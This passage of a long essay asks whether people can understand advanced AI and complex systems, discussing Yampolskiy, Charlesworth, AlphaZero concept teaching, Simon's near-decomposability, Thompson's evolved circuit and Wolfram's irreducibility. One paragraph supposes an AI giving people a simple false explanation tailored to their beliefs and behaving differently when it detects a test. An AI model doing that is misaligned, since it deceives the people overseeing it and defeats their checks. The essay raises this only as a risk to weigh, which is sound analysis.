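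Deutsch could answer that he never meant that following a program is enough for understanding. He thinks people understand things by creating explanations and criticising them, and that a mind that can do this at all can do it without limit. But this further claim doesn't follow from people's ability to carry out any computation. A laptop can run a new program as soon as somebody installs it, while people have to learn new ideas with a working memory that, by Ruelle's estimate, holds about seven items.

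People partly get around this by giving short names to complicated things. Someone who knows what a prime number is can use the idea without going through the definition each time, and mathematicians build new concepts from ones they already have. This works if an explanation can be divided into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. Nobody has proved whether every explanation can be divided this way.

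An explanation could also be too long for one person to read. At a page every two minutes for 16 hours a day, a billion pages would take about 5,700 years. A large team could share the reading, but each member would read only a small part. People who enlarged their memories and lived for thousands of years might manage it alone, though whether they would still be human in the sense that matters here is partly a matter of definition.

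### Is advanced AI incomprehensible?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people will never understand some decisions of advanced AI systems. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of it. He accepts that people can understand simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

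One of Yampolskiy's examples is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. A complete explanation would list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, and would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easier to follow, but he counts it as inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

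However, an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate. Suppose a simpler lender gives points for each fact, adds them up and approves any total above zero. An applicant gets −80 for her debts and missed payments, and the other 98 facts could never add up to more than +50. The lender can then accurately tell her that she was refused because of her debts and missed payments, and that nothing else in her application could have changed the result. If she had got −30 for them instead, the same explanation might mislead her. Guarantees like this are harder to find for a neural network, because the effect of one fact often depends on the others, but Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show that finding them is impossible.

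He also argues that an explanation has to be a shorter version of the whole model that loses no relevant information, and that some strings have no shorter version. But most such strings look random, and a trained network doesn't have to be one of them. AlphaGo Zero's weights have a much shorter exact description, the code that trained it, but that code doesn't explain its moves. So a short exact description isn't enough for an explanation, and the mortgage example suggests it isn't necessary either.

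Another argument uses Gödel's theorem. Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as their proofs, and infers that because some truths have no proof, some decisions have no explanation. But when a program has reached a decision, a record of its steps proves that it reaches that decision from that input. Gödel's theorem could still prevent someone from proving a separate claim, that the decision was the best one.

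Yampolskiy's most intuitive argument starts from the simplified or false answers adults give small children about where babies come from. He expects a superintelligence to have even more trouble explaining some of its decisions to us. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 must be beyond people, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people with one another, and there is no established way to measure what IQ a concept requires. Yampolskiy also says himself that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing one. Still, Deutsch's argument doesn't rule out explanations that are too hard for anybody.

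Yampolskiy's conclusion seems to depend on the words "completely" and "100 per cent". He repeats an argument from his earlier work that a human can't fully understand a mind with far more possible states than a human mind has. By the same reasoning, nobody can fully understand a litre of air, which contains at least ten million times as many molecules as a brain has connections between neurons. But physicists can explain why the air's pressure rises when they heat it in a sealed container.

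So even if Yampolskiy is right about complete understanding, the remainder claim could still be true, since it requires only that people understand some part or aspect. He goes further in his conclusion, writing that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. His own example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen seems to refute this, because a good player can follow the proof that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves.

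More seriously, an AI system could give people a simple but false explanation, perhaps one designed to suit what they already believe. People who can't follow the full explanation might not notice. They could still test the simple one by changing the input and checking whether the system behaves as the explanation implies, though a system that detected the test could behave differently during it.

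### Software equal to one's own mind

Lucas and Penrose assumed that human reasoning is consistent when they argued that human minds are not machines. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) gives a theorem about human limits that doesn't need this assumption. Charlesworth asks whether people could ever fully understand how they themselves respond to questions.

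In his theorem, a reasoner is anything that takes questions and gives answers. She may make mistakes, contradict herself or fail to answer. Charlesworth proves that at least one of the following is true of her:

1. No computer program can accurately simulate her answers.
2. There is a particular program about which she can't correctly answer the question "Does it halt or run for ever?"

If a program S gives exactly the same answers as Ada, we can also mechanically construct a question that she can't answer correctly. As in the proof about the halting problem, we can write a program D that uses S to find out how Ada would answer "Does D halt?" and then does the opposite. If she would never answer, D runs forever, so the correct answer is "no" and she fails to give it.

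The theorem also applies to groups of people. It assumes that questions and answers are finite, that only the first answer counts and that the reasoner gets no outside help. Charlesworth also assumes the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that counts as a computation. To draw a conclusion about understanding from the theorem, he uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's criterion that a person doesn't really understand something until she has expressed it as an algorithm. If no program can simulate Ada, then by this criterion nobody can fully understand her. If a program can simulate her, there is a truth about a variant of that program that she can't master. He concludes that Ada can't fully comprehend herself in either case.

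Knuth's criterion is stricter than the what-if test. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, no program can reproduce the exact times when the atoms in a lump of uranium will decay, but physicists can say how the rate of decay would change if the lump were twice as big.

Ada's blind spot is also very small. If she knows that S simulates her, she can answer "halts" and then add that D will therefore run for ever. The addition is correct but doesn't count because it is her second answer, like the truth about the lamp that the device printed on a second sheet of paper. Ben may get the question right the first time. If Ada and Ben work as a team and a program can simulate the team, the team has its own blind spot, but it needn't affect anything else they want to know.

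The theorem is about software that matches the reasoner, so it doesn't show whether people could understand software that surpasses them. Charlesworth says only that it might not be surprising if they couldn't.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games, provides a small-scale test of this question. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its network, so at least some of what it learned overlaps with what people already know.

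In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has learned and people haven't. For each position, AlphaZero's network calculates lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers used the lists from two stages of the calculation, each 16,384 numbers long. They selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because a concept that only the stronger version had learned was likely to be advanced.

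AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. They represented a concept as a list of weights $v$, mostly zeros, such that the weighted sum of the activations is higher on the preferred path:

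$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

For concepts about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Other positions where the same weights separate good continuations from bad ones then serve as examples of the concept.

The researchers kept only the candidates that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of the example positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these didn't fit AlphaZero's games any better than they fitted human games, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

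Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each first tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
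|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which together are normally worth much less. Schut and colleagues explain that the sacrifice works because the pawn's move weakened the Black king's position, and that White would be losing if the pawn had not moved. A chess player can understand this what-if explanation. Schut and colleagues are less sure what this puzzle has in common with others based on the same concept, so people may understand the examples better than the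 concept.

The results are encouraging but weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. But if each concept counts as one observation, the totals in the table imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain might still be significant by that measure, but by a much smaller margin.

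The experiment also had no comparison group. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have just started looking for strange moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this strong already look for moves that aren't obvious. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

A better test would compare people the machine has taught with people who studied the same material alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a standard of this kind, called ultra-strong machine learning, in which a machine must measurably improve human performance by explaining what it has learned. The strongest version would test whether scientists taught by an AI system can solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

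### Passing on a machine's discovery

A larger experiment did have a comparison group, though the task was much simpler than chess. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. Most people preferred moves that gained points immediately, a strategy that could earn at most 2,000. The best strategy was to accept at least three losses of 50 points early on, because they led to moves worth 400 each. A player who took exactly three losses and then made seven 400-point moves scored 2,650.

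The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were programs that had found the best strategy in a few minutes of training. From the second generation on, each person saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one and studied that player's moves. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

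In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups with machines, somebody in the next generation learned it, and in nine of them people passed it on to each other until the end, though only the first generation included machines. Every network was new, so copying a list of moves wasn't enough. About 30 to 50 per cent of the people in each later generation of these groups also wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose, which suggests they had grasped the idea.

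So people can learn a strategy that they would almost never find on their own. But this strategy can be stated in one sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues chose the task partly for that kind of simplicity. In their pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on. They also contrast AlphaGo, whose ideas human players have taken up, with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's predictions are very useful to biologists but have not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

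## Must a complex system divide into parts that can be understood separately?

Physiologists can study the heart on its own because its pumping depends only slightly on the details of its smallest parts and of the other organs. If every complex system had parts like this, people could study them one at a time, and the remainder claim would be true.

The best-known argument that complex systems tend to have parts that can be understood separately comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon thought that most complex systems are hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own, and so on down to some elementary level. A hierarchy in this sense doesn't need one part to control the others. For example, a body has organs, tissues and cells, and a book has chapters, paragraphs and sentences.

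### The two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he must start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

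If the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added, Tempus's chance of adding the 1,000 parts in a row that he needs to finish a watch is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but his chance of finishing each one without interruption is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent.

Simon compared their speeds by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 times as many units. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work, and Hora about five. And Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. This gives

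$$\frac{1}{111} \times \frac{100}{5} \times 20{,}000 \approx 3{,}600,$$

which Simon rounded to 4,000.

This is a little unfair to Tempus, because it treats each of Hora's attempts as using five parts, when most of them succeed and use all ten. In Simon's model, the average number of parts a watchmaker has to add to complete a unit of $n$ parts is exactly $((1-p)^{-n} - 1)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of an interruption. By this formula Tempus is about 2,000 times slower. The answer depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

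| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | How many times slower Tempus is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

In nature, with no watchmaker, atoms or molecules come together by chance and drift apart again unless they reach a stable arrangement, which can then become a building block for something larger. Simon didn't take his numbers seriously as estimates for biology, but he was confident that complex systems form much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. He concluded that among possible complex systems, hierarchies are "the ones that have the time to evolve".

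A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500, because he can solve each dial separately.

The argument applies to systems that form by joining pieces, in conditions where partly finished assemblies fall apart. It doesn't apply to a process that starts with a whole system and keeps improving it, because that process never has to start again from loose parts.

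It also explains how the pieces came together, but not how they behave afterwards. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but they have since lost most of their ancestors' genes and can't survive outside a cell. A system can therefore begin as independent parts and become much harder to take apart.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's second idea is near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly between subsystems. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles.

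Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. A temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every 20 minutes, but a difference between the rooms takes 35 hours to halve. The temperatures, in degrees, might go like this:

| | Cubicle A1 | Cubicle A2 | Cubicle B1 | Cubicle B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| After three hours | about 22 | about 22 | about 14 | about 14 |
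| After a week | about 18 | about 18 | about 18 | about 18 |

Each room quickly settles at its own average, and the two averages then slowly converge. Simon generalised this in two propositions:

1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

To predict the temperature in room A three hours from now, we can ignore room B. To predict it a week from now, we need room B's average temperature but not each cubicle's. If B1 and B2 had started at 27 and 1 degrees, the last two rows would be practically the same.

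If the cubicles are all the same size, the temperature $T_i$ of cubicle $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i),$$

where $r_{ij}$ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$. The building is nearly decomposable because we can group the cubicles so that every $r_{ij}$ between groups is very small. Simon pointed out that hardly any of the systems one could imagine have this property. Whether real ones do is therefore a question about nature, not logic.

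Simon thought that many complex systems divide into parts that can be understood separately. The bonds that hold a molecule together are typically eight to ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds between molecules, so chemists can often treat a molecule as a unit. Someone studying relations between two countries doesn't have to track how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other. Simon gave the economy as a partial exception, since consumers buy from nearly all industries, even though most industries trade heavily with only a few others.

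### Do people overlook systems without parts?

Simon saw that his evidence might be biased. He warned that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. We may understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it may only look hierarchical because we miss the parts that are not. Because of the watchmaker argument, Simon thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

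The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a similar mistake, in which a man who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. We can likewise learn little about complex systems in general from a list of those that people have managed to analyze part by part. But people also notice systems they can't analyze this way, such as turbulent rivers and financial panics, so the bias probably affects which systems appear in textbooks more than which ones people know about.

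Some systems without a hierarchy are rare because they don't last. Three stars of similar mass, spaced similar distances apart, usually eject one of the three, while a close pair with a distant third star can last for billions of years. This supports Simon, because the evenly spaced stars would break up whether or not anyone observed them.

Casti (1985), in *On System Complexity*, uses the three-body problem to argue that complex processes are irreducible. Mathematicians can solve the motion of two bodies exactly, but they cannot combine two-body solutions into a solution for three. Casti thinks that ignoring any part of a complex process, or cutting any connection in it, usually destroys something essential. He accepts that astronomers can sometimes leave out the Moon and study the Earth and Sun as a pair, but he counts this as a feature of simple systems.

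*On the status of boundaries, both natural and organizational* quotes a definition on which a complex system can't be reduced to two or more distinct systems. If "complex" means this, Simon is wrong by definition. But anyone who adopts the definition still has to show that brains and cities meet it, so the disagreement about how far people can divide them into separate parts remains.

### Weak connections with large effects

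The philosopher Paul Cilliers accepted that hierarchy is essential to complex systems, but he thought Simon was "a little optimistic" about near-decomposability. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, he points out that some connections in real systems cut across the hierarchy, and because they are nonlinear, it is hard to say in general what their effects will be. In an earlier paper, *Boundaries, hierarchies and networks in complex systems* (2001), he argued that hierarchies can overlap so much that it is difficult to say which parts are subordinate to which.

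In Simon's building, heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature, so a weak connection always has a weak effect. But suppose one cubicle contains a sprinkler that goes off at 60 degrees and soaks the whole building. If the cubicle is at 59.9 degrees, a little heat leaking through the wall from the next room can set off the sprinkler.

Simon could reply that we should measure a connection by its effect rather than by how much heat passes through it. He noted that nerves and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. On this measure the sprinkler system connects the rooms strongly, at least when one of them is near 60 degrees. The definition then still works but is less useful, because people would need to know a lot about how the system behaves before they could identify its parts.

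Even without a sprinkler, chaos could make the "short run" in Simon's first proposition very short, because a small disturbance from outside grows in a chaotic subsystem just as a small measurement error does. The essay *Simon on complexity* notes that he discussed chaos in the 1996 edition of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* without changing his view of near-decomposability.

Cilliers suggests that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. He is right that nobody can assume the connections that cut across the parts are minor. But he doesn't show that they are usually important, and in many systems they may not be.

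### Taking things apart as a strategy

Scientists often have to start dividing a system before they know whether it is nearly decomposable. The philosopher William Wimsatt treats decomposition as a rule of thumb that saves effort but goes wrong in predictable ways. For example, a researcher who isolates a part in the laboratory is likely to explain its behaviour by what is inside it and overlook its surroundings.

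Wimsatt also compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. If geologists divide the granite by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity, they get roughly the same pieces each time. Biologists who divide the fly into organs, cell types or chemical processes get pieces whose boundaries cross. A division that helps explain how the fly digests its food may be useless for explaining how it grew.

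In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined how biologists have used this strategy, including in the study of fermentation. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice from crushed yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without living cells. He attributed this to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists later found that fermentation takes about a dozen enzymes working in sequence, and that substances produced late in the sequence affect earlier steps. Buchner's explanation was too simple, but it guided his successors' search.

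Bechtel and Richardson therefore think it can be reasonable to assume near-decomposability at the start, even if it later turns out to be false. The assumption's usefulness isn't evidence that it is true. Better evidence would come from systems chosen for what they do rather than for how easy they are to explain.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, produced such a system in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a computer program evolved an electronic circuit to distinguish between tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

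The program worked with a chip that has 4,096 small units called cells, whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson let it use 100 of them and no clock. The lack of a clock made the task difficult, because each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer.

A string of 1,800 binary digits specified each circuit. The program began with 50 random strings, set up each circuit on the real chip and tested it with ten half-second bursts of tone. It kept the best string unchanged, made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the more successful strings, and repeated the process with each new generation. From about the 4,100th generation, the best circuit made no mistakes that Thompson could see. The run continued to the 5,000th generation and took two to three weeks.

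Tempus's problem never arose, because every string described a complete circuit and the program never lost its best one. Nothing in the process favoured separate parts either. Thompson contrasts this with ordinary design, in which engineers divide a circuit into small pieces and restrict how the pieces can affect each other. They make the circuit nearly decomposable so that they can understand it.

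Thompson then held the output of as many cells constant as he could without making the circuit worse. Only 32 had to stay free. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, but holding them constant still made the circuit worse. The effect was severe for one cell, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

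When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. It worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C but began to make mistakes outside that range. The circuit depended on physical details that a circuit diagram leaves out, including some of the important interactions, so an engineer with the complete diagram could not have divided it correctly.

Engineers later explained much of this. They divided the circuit into three sections, A, B and C. The input voltage alternates between high and low, and the circuit makes its decision within 200 nanoseconds of each fall. Section A then starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the voltage was high, and B and C turn this into a steady output. The engineers could reproduce the behavior of B and C in a simulation. They also found that the apparently unconnected cells sit next to the paths of signals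 from A and affect the circuit by slightly changing the timing of those signals.

The engineers could not explain how A's oscillation depended on how long the voltage stayed high. All the activity they could measure stopped almost as soon as the voltage rose, so nothing in the circuit seemed to be counting. One guess was that a small electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip. Neither a simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

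Thompson's circuit is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every complex system divides cleanly into parts, but not to the remainder claim. People understood two of its three sections quite well. They also had good reason to expect it to keep working, because every high voltage returns the whole circuit to the same stable logical state. But they did not understand the part that measures time, which is what most people would want explained.

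### A chip whose design is known

Even when a system has clear parts, people may fail to find them. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor in the Apple I computer. Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works at every level: the transistors, the logic gates they form, the circuits that add or store numbers, and the cycle in which the processor reads and carries out instructions.

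Jonas and Kording took an accurate simulation of the chip, based on microscope pictures, and studied it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with a recognisable role | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
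| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors that only one game needed | They do basic jobs such as adding and have no special link to that game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The transistors with these relationships don't directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products and say little about how information flows |
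| Testing whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | The registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The removal experiment shows how a correct result can mislead. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the three games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all of them. Removing some others stopped only one game, so a researcher might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". But the researcher would know only what happens to that game without the transistor, not what would happen to a different game.

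The test was harsh in some ways. Jonas and Kording studied only the start of each game and used the methods in a simple form. They think the removal experiments would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. They also warn against generalising too confidently from a processor to a brain. But they had complete data and could change any transistor, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

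The results weaken a possible argument against Simon. Neuroscientists' failure to find clear parts in a brain wouldn't show that it has none, since the same methods would have missed the parts of the 6502. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who already understood binary numbers well might be able to find an adder. If that is right, people may need some idea of what a part does before they can recognise it. Nobody can be sure of having the right ideas about a brain, or about the circuits inside a neural network.

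### Radio chips with strange shapes

In chips for very high radio frequencies, the shape of the metal strongly affects the signal. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* describes the circuits and the electromagnetic fields in such chips as strongly coupled, so engineers can't design one while ignoring the other. Traditionally, they start with standard shapes they understand, such as coils and transmission lines, and adjust them.

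Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton lets a computer choose the shapes of metal structures. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, a designer specifies what a structure should do, and the computer takes minutes to find a shape that does it. The group has used the method for complete circuits as well as single structures. For antennas, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small elements, which allows almost any shape (*Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*). They want designs that engineers would not think of and that may perform better than the standard ones.

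The designers know what each structure is for and can check it by calculating its electromagnetic behaviour, but they have no explanation of why that particular shape works. When Princeton announced the research, Sengupta said that humans can't really understand the structures, although the structures can work better. To find out what would happen if a small piece of metal were missing, the designers would usually have to do a new calculation.

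At a higher level the chip may still be nearly decomposable. Signals enter and leave a structure through a few connections called ports. Suppose a structure has four ports and consists of 256 small squares, each with or without metal, which allows about $10^{77}$ possible shapes. At any one frequency, 16 numbers are enough to describe how a signal entering at each port will come out at all four. If stray fields are weak, the rest of the chip depends on the structure only through these numbers, as in Simon's second proposition. A designer can then understand what the structure does in the chip while knowing almost nothing about why it has its shape.

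This helps less when something goes wrong. ZME Science warns that faults in such designs may be harder to trace and correct. An engineer who measured the signals at the ports might find the faulty structure, but would probably need the computer again to work out which piece of metal to change.

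## Does an unpredictable system always keep some predictable behaviour?

Some systems have no separate parts worth studying. A cellular automaton, for example, is a grid of identical cells that all follow the same rule, and the rule may fit on one line even when the pattern it produces looks random. Anyone who knows the rule can run the automaton, but to understand more than the rule, they have to find some aspect of the pattern that they can predict and explain without running it.

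### Rule 30 by hand

In 1981 the physicist Stephen Wolfram used a computer to go through the 256 simplest cellular automata, known as the elementary ones. Each is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. At every step all the cells change at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a list of eight digits specifies the whole rule. This is rule 30:

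| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the second line, because 00011110 is the number 30 in binary. If the first row contains a single 1 and is otherwise all zeros, the next few rows are:

```
row 0         1
row 1        111
row 2       11001
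row 3      1101111
row 4     110010001
row 5    11011110111
```

For example, the third digit of row 3 is 0 because the three digits above it are 110.

The digits down the middle begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and they still look random after a billion rows. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether there is a shortcut for computing the $n$th digit.

The left edge is much easier to predict. Every row from row 2 on begins 110. The fourth digit depends on the second, third and fourth digits of the row above. The second and third are always 10, and since 100 gives 1 and 101 gives 0, the fourth digit switches every row. In row one million it is 0. Each later digit, counting from the left, depends only on the digit in the same position in the row above and the two digits to the left of that one. If the digits in those two positions eventually repeat in a cycle, the new one does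 too, with a cycle at most twice as long. So the digits in infinitely many positions, counted from the left, eventually repeat. But the cycles may keep getting longer, and the middle digit of row one million is the 1,000,001st from the left, so this doesn't help anyone predict it.

Some rules that look just as random have a shortcut. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. After 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the two cells that many places to its left and right were different at the start, so one comparison gives its value without a step-by-step simulation.

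### What is proved and what is conjecture

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), argues that many systems have no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find the outcome without "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". The "almost" is needed because small savings are always possible. For rule 30, a table could list what the middle two of any six neighbouring cells become after two steps, which would let somebody jump two steps at a time. But a table for jumping ten steps would need a billion entries.

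Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his principle of computational equivalence. According to this principle, almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If rule 30 is as sophisticated as the person or AI system trying to predict it, the predictor has no reason to expect to reach the result in fewer steps than rule 30 takes.

The principle is a conjecture, but Matthew Cook proved one important case, that rule 110 is a universal computer when given the right starting row. No method can predict every program much faster than the program runs, because a program can be written to run the method on itself and then do the opposite. Since rule 110 can run such programs, no method can give a large shortcut for every starting row. Some rows are still trivial to predict, such as a row of zeros.

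*The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) uses the same kind of argument for physical systems that contain a computer. The theorem shows that some irreducible system exists, but not that rule 30 or the weather is one. Although Gorard worked at Wolfram's company at the time, he describes the claim that many natural systems are irreducible as a longstanding conjecture of Wolfram's. Wolfram himself writes only that he strongly suspects that complex-looking systems with a shortcut are very rare.

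Irreducibility is also hard to define exactly. The obvious definition is that nobody can reach step $n$ without going through all the earlier steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a predictor might go through slightly different steps, which should still count as following the system rather than finding a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore gave a formal definition. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every efficient way to compute step $n$ has to pass through an approximation of each earlier step, from which a very short calculation gives the exact step. They proved that no method can then be faster than simulating the process. Applying this result to rule 30 would still require a proof that rule 30 meets the definition.

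### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that an irreducible system always has "an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility", meaning that some things about the system take only limited effort to work out. He thinks scientists typically concentrate on these. If irreducible systems had no predictable aspects, science would be impossible wherever they occur.

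This would largely establish the remainder claim, but Wolfram gives no argument for it where he introduces it. He calls it the key fact that makes science possible, then discusses its consequences. In 2002 he sounded less confident, writing that a great many systems have no reducibility beyond "perhaps some small superficial amount".

Even infinitely many predictable aspects may not include anything people want to know. Rule 30, for example, has infinitely many repeating columns on its left side, but they give no information about the middle. Wolfram accepts that this is often the case, because we can't avoid many questions about nature, whether or not they have easy answers.

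Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find these pockets. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers. He trained it on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It was mostly right where the pattern was simple, but often only vaguely right where it was complicated, with the details wrong. Once it had made a small mistake, the rest of its prediction got worse. More training helped, though by the end Wolfram doubted that it would help much more.

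This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Wolfram used one fairly small network and trained it on at most two in a trillion of the possible starting rows. Its error fell suddenly a few times during training, and he says he can't be sure it wouldn't have done so again. The experiment does show that a network can predict the simple regions of a pattern without anyone specifying where they are. That could help scientists, but they would still have to find out why those regions are simple.

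### Three ways to count bacteria

Philosophers have used irreducibility to argue that some phenomena are unpredictable for any observer, however intelligent. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) replies that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the prediction has to cover every case, extend indefinitely into the future or be perfectly precise.

He uses a population of bacteria that starts with one bacterium and doubles each generation, with no deaths. Here are three ways to find its size after 32 generations:

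| Method | Work needed |
|---|---|
| A. Add one for every bacterium that divides | 4,294,967,295 additions |
| B. Double the total for each generation | 32 doublings |
| C. Calculate $2^{32}$ by repeated squaring | 5 squarings |

Method A follows the process in full detail, while method C jumps to the answer without finding the size of each generation. Even if nobody had thought of C, a person using B could still finish long before a person using A. Some people call a process irreducible if no method like C exists, but such a process can still be predictable.

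Another interpretation relies on the halting problem. Rule 110 is a universal computer, so no single program can answer every question about what it will eventually do. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that several programs might each answer correctly for a large class of starting rows, and scientists rarely need one method that covers every case.

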